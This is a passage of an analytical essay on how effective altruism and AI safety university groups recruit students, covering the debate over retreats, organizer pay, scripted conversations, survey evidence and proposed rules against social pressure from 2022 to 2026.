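Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that her team had been following these problems and that Banerjee was not alone. She apologized for his experience at one of CEA's own events, but disagreed that retreats work mainly by disabling people's judgment. She argued that students rarely have time to think about big ideas and how to act on them, and that retreats let them meet people who have done so. Her own first retreats were intense, and she often felt she didn't belong, but she didn't regret them. She was glad she could return to another community where people could push back on what she had heard. She wanted every member to have such a community and a safe way to leave.

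That directly addresses Banerjee's worry about checking claims, but the checking happens after the retreat, when he thought it was already difficult. It also helps only students who have friends outside EA willing to discuss AI risk.

William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, said he had felt social pressure, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried that he would hold very different views if he had spent his life among different people. He thought it was hard for any group to both look for the truth and try to change the world, because someone who believes the end is near sees a person who disagrees as useless at best. He also said that the movement's core researchers were often much less certain than its atmosphere suggested. He mainly proposed that AI safety should have its own movement, so that it would not end up "eating EA". Another commenter feared that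 a split would leave both sides with even less variety of opinion.

Several commenters thought Banerjee had concluded too much from his five students. One said that two out of five choosing AI safety wasn't strong evidence of groupthink, and that he should have checked whether they could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they had heard. This is a better test than asking about their background. As another commenter pointed out, nobody expects a student who prioritizes climate change to have a degree in climate science.

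The other accounts in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* are mixed. One person said Banerjee's description of retreats matched their own experience "almost disconcertingly". A former organizer elsewhere thought they could have gotten CEA funding by pretending to prioritize AI safety. Someone else remembered a fairly new member who said they "should" believe that AI safety or longtermism came first, but whose real priority turned out to be mental health. But a commenter who had met senior members in the Bay Area said those members had pressed them to explain why they worried about AI and to answer counterarguments. An organizer at the University of Waterloo had seen none of what Banerjee described, but that group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody.

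A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, said its workshops deliberately used the same kind of intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter had always thought this risky but accepted it because the workshops taught people how to think and didn't promote any conclusion. After learning that student groups used such settings to promote a cause, the commenter was much less willing to support the university program as it stood. This is some of the better evidence that the setting matters, because the commenter had helped to use it deliberately.

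One defender, more candid than CEA, argued that some people need pressure before they will take ideas seriously, and that many are grateful afterwards. The commenter thought it was bad that others come to believe through social dynamics without thinking carefully, but said they might still do good work. The commenter wasn't sure that good reasoning should always take priority over impact when the two conflict.

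Banerjee's complaint about pay got a mixed response too. He called his own pay "outrageous" and said it hadn't made him take the job more seriously. He wanted to limit funding to organizers who needed it, or cut pay to about $15 an hour. Another organizer said getting paid had at least doubled the time they spent on their group. A third commenter said organizers who expect more money for promoting AI safety may slowly come to believe in it without noticing why.

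Levin changed his mind the same month. He wrote that he basically no longer endorsed his post, partly because he now saw merit in Banerjee's account of what retreats did. Retreats also cost more than he had realized. He now thought groups should mainly help people learn and become excellent at useful things, and that any event should have a specific audience and subject, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to people who work on it. He preferred to call such events workshops, and he still thought groups should consider running them.

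### What the surveys measured

Between the post and the retraction, Levin helped run two more retreats for the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups, with 85 attendees in all. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) called the retreats "unusually impactful" and reported, without giving a count, that several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to go into AI safety or related work. The guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, among others, so students were discussing AI risk with possible employers and a funder.

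Organizers from Northwestern, Chicago, Michigan and Wisconsin–Madison published more figures for a joint retreat in April 2022. They planned for about 40 people, half newer members and half already committed. Thirty people answered a survey beforehand and only 15 afterwards, partly because positive COVID tests ended the retreat early. On average, newer members said they could comfortably ask 6.4 people in EA for a favor before the retreat and 12.5 after it. Their sense of connection to the wider movement rose from 2.9 to 3.4 out of 5.

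Career intentions appear to have barely changed. Before the retreat, 8 of the 21 people who answered put their chance of a high-impact career at 80% or more, compared with 3 of 7 afterwards. Everyone who compared the retreat with what they would otherwise have done said it was at least as good a use of their time. Two respondents listed dogmatism and "cult mentality" among their concerns about EA.

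An organizer at Tufts tried replacing the introductory fellowship with a four-day retreat, because they estimated that only 2 to 10 percent of students who start a fellowship stay engaged with EA afterwards. (The Harvard and MIT groups did better in the short run, with about 60 of 130 students still attending their AI safety course late in its first term.) The organizer took eight students, five of them beginners, to a house in Maine with four facilitators and four visiting professionals. The beginners covered the main ideas in one day, from cognitive biases and global health to longtermism and AI risk.

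The Tufts plan is unusually frank about technique. The organizer wanted some "manic retreat magic" and said people are most open to new ideas on the last night. A more exclusive image and personal invitations had helped fill places. Someone who decided partway through that EA wasn't for them would basically have to stay and have a bad time. But the program also included sessions on motivated reasoning and criticisms of EA, and a question about what would change students' minds about which causes mattered most.

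The feedback scores were similar to those from an ordinary fellowship, which surprised the organizer. Two attendees immediately joined a more advanced course, one was going on another retreat, and another had come to later events. Four of eight is a higher rate than 2 to 10 percent, but the organizer had personally invited promising students, three of the eight weren't beginners, and coming to a few events doesn't take much commitment.

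CEA paid for many such events. *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024), written by a CEA intern, reviewed 15 of them. Farestvedt interviewed 11 organizers and 4 attendees and read the retreats' own surveys, which asked different questions and mostly went out on the last day. The benefit attendees reported most was deeper connections with other members. They also often said that they had learned more or now took certain causes more seriously. Farestvedt thought retreats might have most of their impact through these friendships, since people who feel at home in a group are more likely to stay, become organizers and eventually do useful work.

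She meant this as a point in favor of retreats, and it may well be one. It is also close to Banerjee's complaint, since a member who stays because of friends has a reason to avoid conclusions that would make those friendships awkward.

These surveys can't distinguish persuasion by argument from persuasion by pressure. A student who followed a good argument and a student who went along with the group will both report new friends, a worthwhile weekend and a changed career plan. Banerjee would have counted as a success if someone had surveyed him on the last day of his retreat. To tell the difference, organizers would have to ask attendees to explain the case for a cause and the best objection to it, then ask again months later, once they have had time to read. They would also need to compare attendees with similar students who studied the same material at home.

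### When there is little time left

Warnings of catastrophe also put pressure on students by making it seem that there is little time to think. If AI will transform the world in three years, a student who spends six months reading the counterarguments has used a sixth of the time left.

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) laid out what groups should do if timelines are short. It cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave even odds that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. It argued that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete after that, so recruiting was "on a deadline". It advised groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, favor small gatherings of well-informed people, and build "tight-knit networks". It also advised them to train successors,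 because timelines could turn out to be longer.

The same guide warned that it is hard for students to bear coursework combined with a fear that "you and everyone you love" will soon die, especially when the people around them don't understand. It said emotional support might become a group's most important function, and it advised leaders to take visible breaks, talk about their feelings and hold social events unrelated to AI.

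This advice is kind and sensible. But if members got a frightening belief from a group and feel understood only there, it is hard for them to argue with the group or leave it. McCurdy's advice to stay part of other communities is more important in that situation, but also harder to follow.

In *Are we cooked?*, a Carnegie Mellon student describes the urgency he felt at a workshop that the MIT and Harvard groups held in March 2026. On the flight there, he wrote down his existing views, including that the world wouldn't end in five years and students shouldn't drop out. In an early session, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience how likely they thought AI was to kill more than a billion people under various conditions. In many talks, speakers warned that AI might automate research within two or three years, so "time is of the essence". Only one speaker came from academia. On Saturday,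 the student was thinking and talking to people from ten in the morning until five the next morning.

He did come to think that there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research soon, and that working at a leading AI company might be acceptable for someone with good intentions. After someone remarked on his wording, he wondered whether his doubts about automated research were just a way of coping. He also felt "alone" for a couple of days afterwards, and learned that other people felt the same after these workshops.

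But he had argued throughout, including on the bus home, about short timelines and whether an academic career still made sense. He still thought people who expected disaster within a few years should be campaigning for regulation, and he still planned to go to graduate school.

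## What rules against pressure did organizers propose, and did practice change?

Organizers proposed most of their rules against pressure in 2022 and 2023. Many of these organizers ran student groups or trained the people who did, and they published much more advice than evidence that anyone followed it.

### Scripts and notes

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking proposed that organizers give up any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. Because many organizers saw nothing odd about scripts or contact databases, he told them to ask a few friends outside EA whether anything new seemed creepy before starting it. He also wanted a "red team", an organization that would look for faults in CEA's strategy and in the activities of individual groups. He suggested offering pizza to students who had quit the introductory fellowship in exchange for their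 honest opinion of it.

Chana Messinger, who did no community building herself, thought organizers could remove much of the discomfort by being open about what they were doing, and she drafted wording for them. An organizer about to give a standard talk would say so, and explain that using one helped the group avoid leaving out important ideas or caveats. Before a one-on-one, the organizer would explain that several people were talking to newcomers and didn't want to repeat themselves, and ask permission to take shared notes. Organizers would also admit that the early dinners covered the less weird ideas and that stranger ones would come later. Messinger meant the wording for cases where it was true, and didn't expect it to solve everything.

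Hawking's rule would end a creepy practice, while Messinger's wording would often let organizers continue it openly. Asking permission is probably enough for note-taking, though a newcomer who has just accepted a free coffee may find it awkward to refuse. A commenter on Hawking's post added that groups should delete the notes on request. Being open about the order of topics is harder, because an organizer who says that stranger ideas are coming has to decide whether to say what they are.

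### Hard selling

In July 2022, two months after Hawking's post, McCurdy published CEA's advice to new organizers, some of it in wording borrowed from the Global Challenges Project. CEA told them to admit when they didn't know something, because very smart students are hard to bluff and the most promising ones were likely to ask questions that nobody had answered yet. Organizers were there to help talented people, "not to evangelize or persuade". If someone stopped coming and didn't return after a few messages, organizers should probably accept that the person had lost interest. But they should also check whether students from minorities or poorer backgrounds were leaving more often than others, since that would suggest a problem with the group.

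The same advice was for organizers to concentrate on the members most willing to act on EA ideas and have many one-on-ones with them. This can put pressure on students even if every organizer is polite. Newcomers have a reason to agree if organizers offer long walks and career help to students who agree and say a friendly goodbye to those who have doubts. Hawking had warned against this. He thought it was fine to offer free pizza for coming to a discussion, but if students could get respect and friends only by saying that AI safety was a big deal, some would say it to get them.

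Accepting that people leave is considerate toward a student who has thought about EA's principles and rejected them, but an organizer can't easily tell that student from Alice, who left because nobody answered her objection.

One reader thought organizers were already too humble. The reader argued that newcomers who ask "what about X?" often want to know what EA has to say about X, that there is often a clear answer, and that giving it is more honest than telling them EA respects many different values. The point about honesty seems right to me, and it doesn't conflict with the rest of the advice, because an organizer can state a firm view and also explain what would change it.

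By early 2023, McCurdy, who trained organizers for CEA, was describing hard selling as a common failure. In a talk at a Bay Area conference, she imagined Skeptical Serena asking Zealous Zack whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action and, if not, whether randomized trials are useless. Zack answers that even 20-year studies show the work is effective. Serena objects that no study can measure every effect, but Zack has already moved on to someone else because he wants to reach as many people as possible. His group ends up full of people like Agreeable Allen and Easily Persuadable Ellie. The example closely resembles Hawking's story of Alice and Bob.

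McCurdy warned about the opposite mistake too. One invented organizer, Overly Open Otis, lets the group spend its time on whatever problem has affected a member personally, which wastes effort and gives a false idea of EA. Another, Exclusionary Enid, dismisses a member's interest in great power conflict because nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and privately decides that he reasons badly. McCurdy suggested that organizers ask themselves whether everyone in their group believed the same things, and whether they had ever dismissed a doubt too quickly.

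She based the talk on anecdotes from almost seven years around university groups, and said she wished she had better data. When she published it in May 2024, she added that she had probably overreacted to the risks. She had become less openly enthusiastic about community building over the previous year, and now thought that was a mistake.

### Stock phrases and closed circles

Some community builders joked that they wanted to indoctrinate people, but that this was fine because EA wasn't a cult. *Think about EA alignment like skill mastery, not cult indoctrination* called this a harmful way to think and proposed teaching EA as a skill that people practice until they understand how its parts fit together. It argued that telling someone superintelligent AI may cause extinction is pointless if they don't believe such a system could exist, so the organizer should find out how they think about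 AI and start from there. The post also warned against groups where newcomers feel out of place.

Its summary went further and said that recruiters "often use techniques associated with cult indoctrination". When a commenter asked for evidence, the author cited about 20 personal observations and gave a simplified example. In it, an effective altruist says that animals may matter morally, the other person disagrees, and the effective altruist replies that *if* animals matter, quadrillions of lives are at stake. The commenter thought this was ordinary bad arguing, and that "indoctrination" suggested deliberate manipulation. A full-time community builder couldn't imagine any group using such techniques as a strategy, and the author agreed that recruiters weren't doing this intentionally.

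The objection shows that "indoctrination" is the wrong word, but the advice is still sound. Lifton's thought-terminating clichés end a discussion whether or not the speaker intends them to, and a student who hears the line about quadrillions of lives still has no answer to her question.

Another commenter had seen charismatic teachers and unquestioning students in martial arts, mathematics and music lessons, so treating EA as a skill might not make it less cult-like. On closed social circles, someone else said that senior people in EA advise members to keep friends outside the movement, but that members befriend each other anyway because they enjoy the company of people who share their values.

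An anonymous member published a longer list of precautions in June 2022. The writer didn't think EA was a cult, because people could leave freely and criticize it openly, but wanted to keep it from becoming one. The writer advised members to keep friends outside the movement, ask them for advice, and listen if those friends worried about the role EA played in their lives. The writer also recommended that local groups find funders other than CEA so they could make their own decisions, that senior members avoid intimate relationships with junior ones, and that bathing suits be the norm at retreats with a sauna.

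One critic replied that the post proposed many changes because of a single risk and mostly neglected other considerations. The critic also noted that frugality, which the post recommended, can itself look cultish. The criticism is reasonable for the list as a whole, but it barely applies to the advice to keep outside friends, which has almost no downside.

### Proposals for AI safety groups

In August 2023, a writer on AI safety recruiting worried that students could finish a reading group believing its conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some skimmed the readings or went along with the facilitator. Recruiters could also mislead students by quoting researchers' average estimate of the risk without mentioning how widely experts disagree.

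The writer suggested that groups read the texts during meetings, open the discussion by asking someone to summarize the argument, and check whether members could make a strong case for or against it. The writer also suggested that organizers invite disagreement, stop having conversations to persuade people, and put that effort into helping students who were already motivated to apply for opportunities.

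Of the proposals, asking students to argue both sides comes closest to testing whether they were persuaded by an argument or went along with the group. The writer also gave reasons to think the problem was overrated. People might do useful research without being able to defend the case for it, and alignment researchers disagree so much that what looks like bad reasoning may only reflect a different starting point.

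A former head of marketing for Columbia's EA group wanted AI safety groups to offer students something other than discussion. His example was ML @ Berkeley, a club whose 50 members spent 15 hours a week on machine learning projects and courses, without pay. It accepted about 7% of applicants. Students would come for the skills, so organizers would have less need to win them over with philosophy.

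An Oxford organizer objected that many machine learning students want research projects, so a group that offered them early might end up training people who only wanted to make AI more capable. The proposal's author replied that groups could use a training course to judge how much applicants cared about safety. He added that talking about AI risk a lot at socials and inviting safety researchers to dinner "might do most of the work". Such socials and dinners would bring back the social influence that other organizers were trying to reduce.

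### Pay, retreats and a separate organization

The clearest change in practice was the end of pay for undergraduate organizers, but the funder's main reason was how the payments looked to others. Rose reported that organizers in Open Philanthropy's surveys said stipends had motivated them and led them to work longer hours. They also said that other students often viewed the payments mildly or moderately negatively. Rose thought that organizers who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay.

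Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that the foundation was giving up a cost-effective use of money to look frugal, and that this would make the movement seem shadier. Another commenter doubted that the stipends were so cost-effective, since an organizer's main job is to interest people in altruism and the pay made that harder.

The change also disadvantaged poorer students. One organizer said a grant was the most important thing that had allowed her to start a group, and feared that only well-off students could now run one. CEA, which took over the funding of EA groups, decided not to pay part-time organizers for the time being but promised to look into paying them. It continued to cover snacks, banners and retreats.

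CEA also tried to choose organizers more carefully. Its program for new groups required at least one organizer to have spent 25 hours on EA ideas. That is not much, but staff treated it as a minimum and also interviewed applicants. McCurdy said in August 2023 that CEA most often turned groups down because their organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them, though she gave no figures. In the interviews, CEA could see how organizers reasoned with its staff but not how they treated students.

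CEA's retreat guidance, updated in September 2024, has a section on community health, the movement's term for members' safety and wellbeing. In it, CEA asks organizers to tell attendees what the retreat is meant to achieve, make sure nobody feels alone, and explain their choice of venue if the only one available looks luxurious. The advice on content recommends deeper connections and concrete next steps, such as a career plan, but does not mention objections or time to check claims, the two things Banerjee had missed most.

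Around the end of 2024, CEA paused its organizer retreat and summer internship because it had fewer than three full-time staff for university groups and wanted them to focus on mentoring. The pause is therefore weak evidence that CEA had accepted the criticism of retreats.

AI safety groups got their own organization, as MacAskill and others had wanted, but for practical reasons. Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, argued that these groups needed more technical training and different publicity, and that CEA's programs were too closely identified with EA to attract many potential organizers. The result was Kairos, founded in mid-2024. By 2026, it had raised $50 million and doubled in size within six months.

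When Kairos took over the funding of AI safety groups in July 2025, Open Philanthropy said that organizers would benefit from more active support than it could give. Covarrubias and Topaz offered each group $500 to start and later a budget worked out with a mentor. Groups without a legal entity would get a card with a spending limit, so the money would no longer go into an organizer's bank account. Only selected graduate students could receive a stipend. With a separate organization, students don't have to accept EA's whole philosophy, but an AI safety group can still press its own conclusions on them.

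### What organizers of AI safety groups thought

Some of the best evidence on whether groups followed the advice comes from organizers of 13 AI safety groups, who pooled their experience when about 70 such groups existed worldwide. Around 15 organizers discussed and voted on a list of claims at a workshop. Nine agreed and two disagreed that students should do the readings during meetings, as the August 2023 proposals had recommended. Yet a large share of groups, perhaps most, still expected students to read at home. The organizers also had practical reasons to prefer reading in meetings. Many students didn't do the readings at home, and those who read in the meeting remembered more.

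The votes on openness were mixed. Nearly everyone agreed that advertising should mention catastrophic risks. But 3.5 voted for and 8 against the claim that groups should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, even if that meant sounding "doomy". (The tally includes half votes.) The claim combined two questions, so some of the eight may have objected only to the gloomy tone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Hawking's rule or Messinger's wording.

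An organizer in Buenos Aires wrote in a comment that their group played down catastrophic risks at first and let the course materials introduce them gradually. A physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research found that AI safety was "much bigger than she expected". The organizer described this as a success, and the professor kept coming, so she presumably didn't mind, but someone else might have felt misled.

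The organizers all agreed that groups should select their members, hold members-only events and remove people who had become inactive. These practices are common in student clubs and make sense for a group that wants to do serious technical work. But they also make belonging more valuable, so members have more to lose by doubting, which was the concern behind the warnings about closed circles. The organizers also strongly favored working with AI ethics clubs, where members would meet people who worry about AI for different reasons.

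These are the opinions of about 15 people who cared enough to attend a workshop, and nobody checked them against what happened in meetings.

### Falling numbers and newer complaints

Participation fell in at least one country. In a reply to *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (Leong, 2024), James Herbert reported that about 291 people completed introductory fellowships at Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a drop of 27%. FTX had collapsed in between, and organizers told Herbert that students were much less interested in EA programs but very interested in AI safety ones. Recruiting methods such as scripts and one-on-ones are a poor explanation for the drop, because AI safety groups recruited in much the same way and should have lost students too.

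In May 2026, a first-year organizer wrote in the same thread that, of about 200 people who came to talk at the group's stall, one came to say that EA let rich people feel good while doing bad things. Another club withdrew from a joint event after its members raised concerns about EA. The organizer suspected that FTX had prompted both incidents but didn't know, and didn't mention anyone calling the group a cult.

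Complaints about pressure continued, some of them from organizers. In 2025, one who had attended a gathering of British organizers wrote that groups focused too much on not looking like a cult and too little on behaving less like one. To this organizer, one-on-ones felt like contracts, and fellowships created an awkward hierarchy. Organizers answered doubtful students by sending links, the organizer wrote, and didn't know what to say when a student raised a point the links didn't cover. Even pointing students to criticisms of EA could be a way of humoring them while assuming they were wrong.

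The organizer wanted to replace many fellowships with weekly socials, games and casual conversations, where students might decide that EA wasn't for them. Several people at the gathering seemed never to have considered this, which suggests that the 2022 advice hadn't reached everyone.

A former CEA employee made a more serious criticism in 2026. He had managed grants to community builders from 2018 to 2021, and had judged their work mainly by whether group members went on to potentially high-impact jobs. He now thought this was a mistake because many of these community builders also gave career advice, and their funding depended on what their advisees chose to do. He said he would be wary of sending students to a university careers counselor who worked under those terms.

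He didn't know how much this had changed organizers' behavior or how common such evaluations still were. But he thought CEA's focus on growth kept up the same pressure, because people who already agree are easier to engage. He gave CEA credit for running a criticism contest and for admitting people to conferences on the basis of principles, but called these patches on a system that encouraged the opposite. Four years earlier, Hawking had told organizers to stop thinking in terms of producing more highly engaged members.

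A longtime member replied that people in EA still reasoned together about how to do the most good, even if they spent less time in local groups or on the forum. The member agreed that open-ended debate had declined, but thought this was legitimate when AI might leave little time to act.
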